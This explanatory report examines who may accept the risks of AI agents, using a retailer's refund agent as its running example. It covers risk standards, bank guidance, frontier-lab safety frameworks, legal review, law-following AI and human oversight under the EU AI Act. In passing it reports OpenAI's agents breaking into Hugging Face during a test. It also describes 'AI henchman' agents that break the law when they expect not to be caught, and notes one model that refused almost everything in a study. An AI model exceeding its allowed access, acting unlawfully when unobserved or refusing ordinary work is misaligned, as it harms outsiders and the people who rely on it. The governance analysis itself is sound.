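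ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, requires an organisation to identify an owner for each risk and have that owner approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. The organisation chooses the owners, so how well this works depends on whether it picks people with real authority.

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, matches the rank of the decision-maker to the size of the risk. Engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability. Under the defence acquisition rules that the standard relies on, a programme manager may accept a low or medium risk, but a serious risk must go to a programme executive officer and a high one to the acquisition executive of the service concerned. For serious and high risks, a representative of the equipment's future users must formally agree first. The retailer could copy this by letting the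 team leader accept small changes and leaving decisions about risks to customers' safety to the directors.

NIST's separate *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and more general. It lists the four treatments and makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk, but it does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. Joshi and colleagues observe that it also does not specify how software should enforce its aims while an agent is running. They take NIST's later initiative on standards for agents as a sign that such standards are still being written.

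### Banks and the April 2026 guidance

Bank regulators have not yet set rules for agents, although banks have long had to manage the risk that a mathematical model gives a wrong answer. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaced guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can therefore apply the guidance to a statistical model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, but not to an agent that reads the prediction and writes to the borrower.

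The same footnote leaves the bank responsible for the agent, because the bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for any system the guidance omits. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the Federal Reserve states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators may still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices. A board would be unwise to treat the exclusion of agents as permission to use them freely.

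For now, each bank has to decide what evidence it needs before accepting an agent's risk. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", which would also work well for agents. This means criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. An executive who accepts an agent's risk after such a challenge has better evidence than one who has only heard from the team that built it. According to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*, the regulators have also promised to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which may lead to more specific guidance.

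### Risks to people who never agreed

The refund losses are the simple case because the retailer bears them itself. Leaks of customers' addresses are harder because the customers bear most of the harm, and the retailer's accounts may not reflect it. Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 of the agent's emails and finds that none disclosed an address to the wrong person. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 60 leaks among 20,000 emails a month. If the retailer sends each victim a $50 voucher, those leaks would cost it $3,000 a month, slightly less than the mistaken refunds.

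The directors gave the head of customer operations authority over the company's money, but they could not give her authority over the customers' safety because they never had it themselves. Her acceptance of the leak risk settles whether the company will go ahead and who inside it must answer for that decision, but it does not make the risk acceptable to the customers.

Government standards can obscure this difference. Under the NIST framework, the authorizing official weighs risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency. That official works for a government that answers, at least indirectly, to the people at risk, and a private company does not gain the same public authority by copying the approval procedure.

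Customers sometimes agree to a risk by accepting the retailer's terms, but few people read such terms. Mills (2026) warns in *The Mills Review*, a report on AI for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that consent given once may be insufficient when an AI system keeps acting for a consumer, who may be harmed before noticing anything. However good the terms are, some people exposed to the risk will never have accepted them. If a customer orders a gift for her sister, the agent has access to the sister's address, although the sister has never dealt with the retailer.

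Since the retailer cannot ask everyone for consent, something else must take its place. Legal duties that a company cannot sign away partly do this. Under European data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for complying with the law and must be able to show that it does. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an agent is itself such a decision, so the organisation remains responsible for what the agent does with the data. Accepting a risk internally would not reduce the retailer's duties to its customers.

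Reed and colleagues find that in practice regulators' guidance and enforcement policies soften such apparently absolute duties to something like due diligence, partly because no system of governance can prevent every failure. The law therefore leaves people exposed to some residual risk, but a legislature and a regulator have decided roughly how much, and the public can press them to change it.

Regulators can also see risks that no single company can. If many retailers use the same language model, each may reasonably accept a small chance that it fails, but none has accepted the chance that one faulty update makes them all start leaking addresses in the same week. Mills describes this problem in finance, where firms that share a model may fail together or behave alike, and concludes that supervisors need to look across the whole system.

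Compensation works well for losses of money. If a refund is too small, the retailer can nearly make up for it by paying the difference and apologising, provided that the customer notices and has someone to complain to. Mills reports that around 26 percent of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, although few realise that the formal routes to redress will not apply. No later payment can undo the leak of an address for someone hiding from a violent former partner. Where compensation cannot repair the harm, the retailer has a much stronger reason to avoid or further reduce the risk than to accept it.

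A public threshold lets people argue about a risk before it harms them. The UK's safety standard for self-driving cars is one example. UK financial firms work under a weaker version. They are legally required to identify the services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to consumers, and to set a limit on how long each may be out of action. The firm chooses the limit, but a regulator can challenge it.

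These substitutes overlap, and none is as good as consent. For the address leaks, the retailer could combine them by meeting its legal duties, hiding addresses wherever possible, telling affected customers promptly and paying for their losses. The head of customer operations would then have a defensible reason to accept the remaining risk, which she would not have if she could show only that the vouchers were cheap.

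### Frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can create risks for people who have no dealings with them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. A laboratory's executives can accept the risk of losing money on a training run, as the retailer accepts its refund losses, but their authority to accept risks to outsiders is much less clear.

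The laboratories have written their own rules about who may accept a risk. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its May 2025 version, gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, before proceeding.

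Both sets of rules named a decision-maker and required evidence, so they met much of the standard for a valid acceptance, but they did not give the people at risk a say. Each company has rewritten its rules more than once and can do so without asking anyone outside the company. The directors may question the chief executive closely, but the public did not choose them.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose under stated conditions. It would improve the evidence for a decision to accept a risk, because a reader could check each step and find the weakest one. Someone must still judge whether the argument is good enough. If the laboratory's own executives judge it, the decision stays internal, whereas a public body that could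 reject the safety case and stop the run would give people outside the laboratory some representation.

Competition makes this more pressing, because a laboratory that waits for better evidence may fall behind one that doesn't. Mills considers a similar race among financial firms and suggests that personal accountability could restrain it. A firm that pursues growth above all else may treat a fine as a business expense, but its executives can't dismiss personal sanctions as easily. The UK rules he has in mind apply to financial firms, so extending the idea to AI laboratories would require new legislation.

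### The Senior Managers Regime

Those rules, the Senior Managers Regime, are a useful test of whether a single named person can answer for a complex system. A financial firm assigns each main area of its business to a senior manager, whose appointment the FCA must approve. A formal statement lists the manager's responsibilities, and she must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in her area. The standard concerns her own conduct, so she must show that she governed the area properly but doesn't have to guarantee that nothing goes wrong.

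Mills examines how this holds up as people hand more work to AI. He describes five roles for people, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who watches it act within agreed limits. He thinks the regime works well in the first three roles, where people still make the decisions. Oversight becomes harder in the fourth, where a person only approves actions the AI has prepared. In the fifth, where a person only observes, he expects firms to struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The refund agent involves the last two roles, because the team leader approves claims above $500 and people only observe the rest.

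The regime seems likely to stay. According to Mills, no firm argued for changing its model of accountability, though many wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. In its summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the regime to remain unchanged and the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. When it published the review, the FCA said that relying on the regime had been critical to keeping pace with AI. The FCA has an interest in defending its own approach, but the firms subject to the regime broadly agreed.

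### When one owner lacks control

The risk managers at the roundtable doubted that naming one accountable person is enough. A bank's agent may use identity checks, fraud signals, product information and messages to customers, each of which belongs to a different department. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* reports the managers' view that forcing accountability onto one owner often places it on the people least able to control the outcome. The speakers are anonymous and Cisco helped convene the event, so this is better evidence of industry opinion than of how often the problem occurs.

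The problem is plausible, though. If the refund agent wrongly rejects honest customers because the payments team changed its fraud filter, the head of customer operations may not know about the change. It would be unfair to blame her for the filter, but the directors can still expect her to find out which other systems the agent depends on before she accepts its risk, and to accept it only on condition that she is told when those systems change.

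The retailer can also divide responsibility. The payments manager answers for the filter, the software company answers for the updates it promised, and she answers for the decision to run the whole process. When two departments share a system, NIST allows co-authorizing officials who put their agreement in writing. Reed and colleagues likewise want regulators to recognise what developers and other suppliers contribute to a risk, while the regulated firm keeps the main responsibility.

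If she can't get the information she needs or can't stop the agent, she is the wrong person to accept the risk. The decision should move up to someone who can do both, even if that person is the chief executive. The objection is therefore a strong argument against appointing an owner for convenience, but it doesn't show that an organisation can do without one.

Personal accountability can also give the owner a reason to avoid learning about problems. Reed and colleagues warn that thorough monitoring produces evidence of a firm's failings, and that a firm can plausibly claim ignorance if it does only minimal monitoring. A manager who fears for her job may prefer a vague monthly summary to a list of every leaked address. The directors should therefore make good monitoring a condition of accepting the risk and treat its absence as a failure in itself.

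### When the owner no longer makes the decisions

Another objection is that people cannot answer for decisions they did not make. Shabad (2026) argues in *The three-year test* that accountability requires someone who understood the situation, weighed the alternatives and could have chosen differently. When an agent makes the decisions, he says, the remaining managers can describe what it did but can't really answer for it. He thinks complete logs give false comfort because they record every input and output without showing that anyone understood the decision.

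Part of the answer depends on which decision is in question. The head of customer operations decided that the agent could pay claims of up to $500 without approval, that a 0.2 percent error rate was tolerable and that the test was good enough. She could have chosen a lower ceiling or kept the work with her staff. She didn't decide to pay a particular false claim, but she can explain the decisions she did make, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent accepted that claim.

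The objection has more force when she doesn't understand what she is signing. Shabad describes how skills can disappear after a company automates a task. Experienced staff start reviewing a system's recommendations instead of doing their own analysis, new staff learn only to use the tool, and the people who remember the reasons for the old rules retire. After a few years, the retailer may have nobody who knows enough about returns to tell whether the agent's test cases were realistic, so a signed acceptance would rest on poor judgement. The retailer could guard against this by having staff continue to handle a sample of claims themselves.

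He proposes testing whether a senior leader could explain a decision from three years ago under hostile questioning, without preparation or documents. He supports this test with the case of Danske Bank, which was at the centre of a money-laundering scandal in 2018. The Danish regulator found that the bank had documented its decisions poorly and that its leaders couldn't answer a number of questions. The case shows the harm done when leaders don't understand their organisation, but it is weak evidence about AI because Danske's trouble did not come from handing decisions to agents.

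The ban on documents also seems too strict. A manager who decided carefully can forget the details within three years, and a confident speaker can invent good reasons afterwards. A record written at the time, with the options she rejected and her reasons, is better evidence than either person's memory. The directors should ask her to explain that record in her own words. She will find this difficult if she only signed what someone else, or a language model, wrote.

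### Continuous automated authorisation

Some of this may look out of date when software can check an agent's controls every minute. A monitoring system could renew the agent's permission while the results stay good and withdraw it when they worsen, so a manager would not have to sign a form twice a year. An expiry date six months away offers little protection if the supplier updates the model a week after she signs, and monitoring would solve that problem.

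NIST already allows for something similar, which it calls ongoing authorisation. An agency with mature monitoring may replace the authorisation's end date with a review frequency. Software can collect the evidence, report on the state of the controls and pass on the terms of the authorisation. NIST uses the term "automated authorization decision", but still holds the authorizing official responsible and accountable for explicitly understanding and accepting the risk of continued operation. The official must review the information at the set intervals and determine whether the risk is still acceptable.

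In the refund case, suppose the error rate rises from 0.2 to 0.35 percent. The expected loss rises to $5,600 a month, which exceeds the directors' limit of $5,000, so the monitor pauses the agent. The monitor acts faster than any manager could, but the directors still have to decide whether to raise the limit to $6,000 for the Christmas season or accept slower refunds.

Monitoring can also miss a change in the harm an error can do. If the retailer starts selling medical devices, a leaked order may reveal a customer's illness as well as her address. An automatic check that only counts leaks would keep renewing the permission if their number stayed the same. The retailer therefore needs a rule that a new product line triggers a fresh decision, and a regular review in case nobody thinks to apply the rule. Between reviews, the agent keeps running because the head of customer operations last accepted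 the risk, and the directors can ask her why she hasn't withdrawn that acceptance.

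## Legal review of what an agent may do

The head of customer operations can accept the cost of mistaken refunds, but she can't make an unlawful refund policy lawful by signing off on it. A lawyer reviews whether the policy is lawful, and any conditions the lawyer sets become terms of her risk acceptance.

### What a permission table leaves open

A permission table lists the actions each agent can take. Suppose the marketing department notices that the refund agent can already send gift cards, and asks it to offer a $60 gift card to anyone who requests a $50 cash refund. Every step is on the agent's list and the amount is far below the $500 ceiling. A lawyer would still ask:

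- May the retailer do this at all? If the law entitles a customer with a faulty kettle to cash, the retailer may have to tell her so.
- May the agent commit the retailer to it? A customer who takes the card may be giving up a legal claim, and the retailer may want only certain people to settle claims on its behalf.
- Which duties follow? The retailer may have to record the customer's choice or disclose that software made the offer.
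- Is the offer fair on these facts? An offer that is reasonable for an unwanted lamp may mislead someone whose kettle is dangerous.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also separates technical authorisation from legal authority. In one of its examples, the controls let an agent contact an approved supplier, but the agent then places an unauthorised order above the spending limit its company gave it. Other legal duties would not appear in any permission table. The paper's example is Australian privacy law, which from December 10, 2026 requires the disclosure of automated decisions that use personal information.

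A series of permitted steps can also have an unlawful effect. Artzt and deVadoss point out in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that each step an agent takes may look minor while the whole chain affects someone's job, credit or legal position. Discrimination is a good example. In the simulated return cases described earlier, extraverted customers got better results than agreeable ones. If the refund agent is more generous to people who write confidently, a lawyer would ask whether customers writing in a second language get less. Some legal systems prohibit a practice that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. No single refund would reveal the problem, so someone has to compare thousands of them.

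*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that laws written with people in mind may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of software. An employee who talks a few hesitant customers into accepting gift cards does little damage, but an agent could learn which of 20,000 customers will settle for less and make each of them the lowest offer they are likely to accept. A reviewer who checks only whether a rule forbids the individual offer would miss the combined harm.

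### When to review

The retailer needs a legal review at four moments, and the question is different each time.

| Moment | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | Do its instructions give customers everything the law entitles them to? |
| When its tools or purpose change | It can now cancel orders. May the retailer cancel a sale after taking payment, and with what notice? |
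| Before certain acts | A customer burned by a heater offers to drop her claim for $400. May the agent agree? |
| After an incident | It sent a customer's address to a stranger. Whom must the retailer tell, and how soon? |

Legal review before deployment matters most when software will repeat one legal mistake thousands of times. Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated decisions to raise debts without adequate legal control. It led to a Royal Commission, repayments and compensation. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly found people guilty of unemployment insurance fraud between 2013 and 2015, and a class action was settled for $20 million in 2022. Neither system was an AI agent, but an agent can repeat a mistake just as fast. Checking the arithmetic of individual decisions won't help if the legal basis of the scheme is wrong.

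The heater claim shows why a money limit is a poor trigger for legal review. The $400 payment is within the agent's limit, but the retailer could be settling a serious injury claim or suppressing a warning about a dangerous product. Artzt and deVadoss want human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about essential interests such as jobs, housing and healthcare. For the retailer, sensible triggers would include an injury, a threat to sue and a request from the police. The agent must also recognise these triggers however the customer words them, because a filter that searches for "injured" will miss "it took the skin off my hand".

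After an incident, lawyers often need to know what someone intended, because some offences and civil wrongs depend on it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that intent and *mens rea*, the guilty mind that many crimes require, don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems. Asking the agent why it sent the address doesn't help much, because Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will produce a plausible explanation that need not reflect how it reached its decision. The lawyer will learn more from the logs, and from the instructions and the people who wrote them.

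### Which rules can become code

A rule can be written as code if software can look up every fact it depends on. For example, if a law lets customers return goods within 14 days of delivery, software can compare two dates and always give the same answer. Blycha and colleagues put spending ceilings, access permissions and expiry dates in this group. A ban on misleading customers is much harder to code, because whether a sentence misleads depends on what the customer already knows and what the retailer has left out.

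Even the 14-day rule needs some legal work, such as deciding whether "delivery" includes leaving a parcel with a neighbour. The programmer also needs to know which version of the rule applies. When the retailer shortened its return period from 60 days to 30, people who had bought under the old terms may have kept the longer period. If so, an agent that applied the newest rule to everyone would have wrongly refused some of their returns. Legislation creates the same difficulty, so Blycha and colleagues want the record of each decision to show both the date on which a provision applied to the act and the version in force when the software evaluated it.

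Programmers have been turning laws into code for decades. In 1986, Sergot and Kowalski showed that they could write the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program, including exceptions that override general rules. The French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language that places each line of code beside the statutory text so that lawyers can compare them. In 2020, the Australian state of New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming into code, which its consumer agency used to build a compliance tool. Most of this work, known as "rules as code", is still at the pilot stage and covers matters such as tax calculations and eligibility for benefits.

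Blycha and colleagues suggest keeping a vague standard in words and adding a coded rule that covers part of the conduct. In their example, an agent must act "as a good agent" and must also call home five times a day for instructions on how many movie tickets to buy. The code does not define a good agent. The retailer could likewise keep "do not mislead customers" and add a coded rule that blocks any email saying that the finance department has a case unless the case is in that department's queue. A person or a second model could also judge each message against the wording and refer doubtful ones to someone responsible. In a dispute, the words prevail over the code unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

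This would stop the agent from telling the lie about the finance department in the earlier test case, but it might invent a new one. Blycha and colleagues concede that neither a spending limit nor a list of approved trading partners would prevent a pricing practice that misleads customers, so the retailer could follow all its coded rules and still break the law.

### Applying "reasonable" to new facts

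Suppose the law requires the retailer to take reasonable care of customers' data. Each month, hiding most addresses from the agent would cost $2,000 and prevent 30 leaks that would cause an average of $100 of harm each. The precaution would prevent $3,000 of harm for $2,000, so on an economic test the retailer should pay for it.

Jurors may not reason this way. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how people judge whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Jurors gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars favour the economic factors. If few retailers hide addresses, a jury might therefore excuse this one. Language models showed the same tendency as the jurors. Replications found many other cases where models matched human judgements,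 but also cases where they differed, sometimes depending on the model.

A model could therefore become good at predicting what a jury would say. The retailer would still have to decide whether to protect its customers only as well as its competitors do. Agents are also so new that there may be no common practice for a jury to consider.

One proposal from the workshop literature would treat an AI system's conduct as unreasonable if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same work. If this test applied to wrong refunds, the agent's 0.2 percent error rate would pass when staff get 0.3 percent wrong, because the combined rate would lie between the two figures. The test becomes weaker as agents take over the work, because the combined rate moves closer to their own. Once similar agents do nearly all of it, each will look reasonable however badly they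 all perform.

### Disabling an agent and ending its authority

Suppose a fraudster finds a way to trick the refund agent, and the directors withdraw its authority at noon. Engineers disable its account at 12:20, but in the meantime the agent emails 15 customers promising refunds. Disabling the account prevents further promises, but it doesn't settle whether the retailer must keep those 15. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing that its authority has ended.

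Conversely, engineers might disable the agent while its authority formally remains in force. A second agent, to which it had delegated some work, could then continue with credentials that everyone accepts as valid.

Blycha and colleagues propose a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would link the withdrawal of an agent's authority to stopping the agent. Each agent would have an entry in an independent register that ties it to an identified person or company, and a legal document readable by software would state what it may do. Withdrawing the agent's authority would cancel its credentials and those of every agent working under it. Software used by the other parties to a deal would refuse cancelled credentials. The system would record when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so a court could see what happened in between. If stopping the agent completely would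 cause serious losses, its owner could narrow its powers instead.

The architecture is a proposal, and its designers list empirical validation as an open question. It works best between companies that have joined the system and agreed on its terms. Legislation would determine whether an entry in the register counts as notice to anyone else. A customer reading the agent's email has no software to check its credentials, so the retailer would still have to tell her that the agent had lost its authority.

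Part of the idea is useful without a register. The retailer can name the people who may end the agent's authority, and record when they end it separately from when the agent is technically shut down. It can also keep a list of open conversations so that staff know whom to notify.

### Where the law looks for a person

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of Australia's Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter did not record a decision. Blycha and colleagues explain that the majority required a mental process in which an authorised officer reached a conclusion. On that reasoning, even an accurate letter would not be a decision if no officer had made one. The rule can also hurt people who receive favourable letters, because they may be unable to rely on them. A government department that uses agents needs to know which decisions the law reserves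 for its officers, and must send those decisions to them before the agent acts.

Lawyers can face personal penalties for what they submit to a court. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 sanction in 2023 on a lawyer for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Models have improved since then, and software can check whether a cited case exists. Better software would make such mistakes rarer, but the lawyer would still be the only one the court could sanction for them.

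Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of each new weapon, means or method of warfare before any particular attack is considered. Blycha and colleagues accept that a weapon running under their architecture would still need this review. Even if the weapon passes, each attack must also satisfy the rules of distinction, which separates military targets from civilians, and proportionality, which weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage. Blycha and colleagues allow software to inform these judgements but leave the decisions to the commander and the legal officer.

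International law may eventually include more rules on human control of autonomous weapons. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate other autonomous weapons.

### Agents that follow the law themselves

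O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to obey the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Such an agent is loyal to the person it works for but refuses to break the law for them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps the person it works for and it expects to get away with it. If the retailer told its agent to lie about the finance department, a law-following agent would refuse, while a henchman would send the email unless it expected to be caught.

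O'Keefe and colleagues seriously challenge the idea that legal review needs people. They argue that models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, with some reliability, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code. Earlier scholars often assumed that they would, which would leave vague standards to lawyers. Models can also look up statutes and court decisions, so an agent could consider the law before every action. A company that consulted a lawyer each time would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

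Government is their strongest example because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits after harm has occurred. Human officials may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison. An agent has neither restraint unless its designers build in an equivalent.

Test results give the argument some support. LegalBench is a set of legal tasks, such as applying a rule to facts. On an early version, GPT-4 applied rules correctly in 82.2 percent of cases, while models recalled the rules only 59.2 percent of the time. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the benchmark. They also report that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022. Newer models probably do even better.

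These results don't show that a model can replace the retailer's lawyer. LegalBench has no human baseline, so a score on it can't show that a model matches lawyers. A law school exam also gives the student the relevant facts, while the lawyer reviewing the heater claim has to discover that the customer was burned, that other customers have complained and that nobody has told the safety team.

Two studies from 2026 tested models on a job closer to real use, answering questions for Australian governments. As Blycha and colleagues describe, Kereopa-Yorke and Praino put a layer of fixed software around four leading models. It restricted their sources, enforced citations, and declined high-risk questions or sent them to a person. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved every model. In the earlier study, Kereopa-Yorke and other colleagues tested ten models. Without a similar layer,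 one model refused almost everything and another almost nothing, a gap of 95.9 percentage points. The layer reduced the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates to 21.9 points.

The two studies suggest that whether a model stops to ask for help depends heavily on the software around it. They don't show how well agents follow the law over many steps, because Kereopa-Yorke and Praino limited their recommendations to single answers and excluded agents. Language models also drafted and audited the questions in the earlier study, which may have made the tested models look more consistent than they would be on questions from the public.

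Even if agents reasoned better about the law, their designers would still have several choices to make, including how the agents should interpret it. A textualist follows the words of a law, whereas a purposivist gives more weight to its aim. Suppose a law guarantees refunds for "unused" goods. A textualist agent might refuse a refund for any coffee machine with grounds in it, while a purposivist agent might refund one that the customer had tried once to see whether it worked. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note that such choices can move money between consumers and companies. An agent would apply its designers' choice to every customer.

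Someone must also decide how strictly the agent should obey the law. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and constant automated compliance could mean that rules are applied more aggressively than legislators ever expected. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting an agent take some legal risk. The retailer would then need to limit that risk, much as it sets a risk budget for mistaken refunds.

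Their proposal also gives human lawyers and public institutions a role. They think agents should consult lawyers in some situations, and they suggest that deployers might have to show that an agent follows the law before being allowed to use it for high-stakes purposes. They are mainly writing about future agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. Such agents would by definition be good at legal research, so the hard part is establishing that a particular agent has reached that level.

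### If models match lawyers in accuracy

Suppose the retailer gives 500 past legal questions to its lawyers and to a model, and independent graders who can't tell who wrote each answer find the model as accurate as the lawyers. If the model's mistakes are also no more serious, the retailer no longer has a performance reason to send routine questions to a lawyer. The retailer could reasonably let the model review new instructions and refer only unusual ones to a lawyer.

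The retailer should still avoid having a model review its own actions, since a misunderstanding of the law could affect both the action and the review. A different model would help if it didn't share that weakness.

The legal reason would still apply wherever a law reserves the decision for a person, as the majority found in *Pintarich*. Whether a law does so depends on its wording, and a duty to carry out a review doesn't always require a human reviewer.

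Accuracy is also harder to measure when the law is unsettled. If no court has considered whether an agent may offer gift cards in place of cash, two good lawyers may disagree, and graders have no established answer to compare with the model's. The retailer has to act on one interpretation before a court decides. As with the risk budget, a model can do the analysis, but the directors need someone who can explain why the company went ahead.

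The retailer's chief lawyer could adopt the model's opinion if she understood its reasoning, had checked how reliable the model was on similar questions and had the power to stop the offer. The need for someone to be answerable is therefore a reason to keep a person who approves the legal position, but not necessarily a team of lawyers who examine every refund.

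## When human approval is a real decision

A lawyer who adopts a model's opinion has made a decision only if she could have rejected it, and the same applies to the retailer's team leader. When the refund agent submits a $740 refund for a damaged sofa for her approval, she can compare the photographs with the delivery record, or she can click "approve" because the last 60 requests were fine. The log records the same approval either way, so it doesn't establish that anyone actually oversaw the agent.

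### Approval, supervision and limits

People can oversee an agent by approving each action before it happens, by watching the agent and interrupting it when something looks wrong, or by setting limits in advance and letting it act on its own within them.

Requiring human approval for each action can prevent harm if the reviewer recognises it. Each request takes some of her attention, and the customer has to wait for her decision. A policy engine can respond to a high score by requesting approval, so whoever sets the thresholds also determines how many requests she receives.

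Supervision lets the agent work without waiting for approval, but the supervisor sees a problem only after it has begun. If a fraudster gets a $500 refund every ten seconds and the supervisor checks the payments screen every half hour, she could find 180 false refunds worth $90,000. Supervision therefore suits harm that builds up slowly or that someone can reverse.

A limit works without anyone watching the agent. A cap of $5,000 an hour would stop the same fraudster after ten refunds. But the person who sets the cap is deciding about cases she hasn't seen, so it will sometimes delay honest customers on a busy day.

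A company can also have people approve the agent's plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented but only 3 percent of its permission requests for individual actions. Part of the gap must exist because most single commands are harmless, while a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, someone reading a plan can see what the agent is trying to achieve, which is often unclear from one command.

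### Visibility, competence, authority and time

Approval is a real decision if the reviewer would probably have refused a bad request. She can do that only if she sees the relevant facts, understands them, has enough time, and has the power to act on them.

Visibility depends on what the screen displays. If the team leader sees only the agent's summary, "damaged on arrival, customer verified, eligible", she can't check whether it is true. She needs the photographs, the delivery record, the customer's earlier claims and the relevant part of the refund policy. Checking is harder when one agent examines the photographs, another reads the policy and a third prepares the payment, because no single log contains all the reasoning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, recommends a standard, readable form for each handover,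 with the objective, the two agents involved, the task and its context. It also considers a model's written reasoning worth examining, even though that reasoning isn't fully reliable.

A competent approver can tell damage in transit from damage by a cat, but she may lose this skill once the agent handles most claims.

A reviewer needs more than a "refuse" button to have real authority. If she can approve a claim with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it, and her manager measures her on claims closed per hour, she has good reason not to refuse even though she formally can. She also needs to be able to stop the agent. If she finds that three other customers have already sent the same sofa photograph, refusing this claim won't prevent the agent from paying the next one.

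The sofa claim might take her three minutes to check properly. Time is the easiest of the four conditions to measure and probably the easiest for a company to reduce by accident, since reviewers have less of it for each case whenever the agent gets more work and the team stays the same size.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers most of these conditions for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). The developer must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

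The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article mentions time for review. A regulator could fairly argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in a few seconds per case, or that support includes enough colleagues, but the text sets no minimum review time or staffing level.

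Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can exempt uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the rule disproportionate.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act this year, postponed them. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law covers.

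The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, because refunds for household goods are not among the listed fields. If the retailer used a similar agent to screen job applicants, it would have to meet the full requirements from December 2027. The Act doesn't require the retailer to apply the same conditions to the refund agent, but doing so would be sensible.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

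European data protection law already restricts decisions that no person has really made. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) quotes Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can at least give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

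This raises the question of how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The court considered it in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, and it gave her the score and a broad description of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

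If the court had accepted this, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if clients such as banks give the score a determining role in granting credit. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score leads the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

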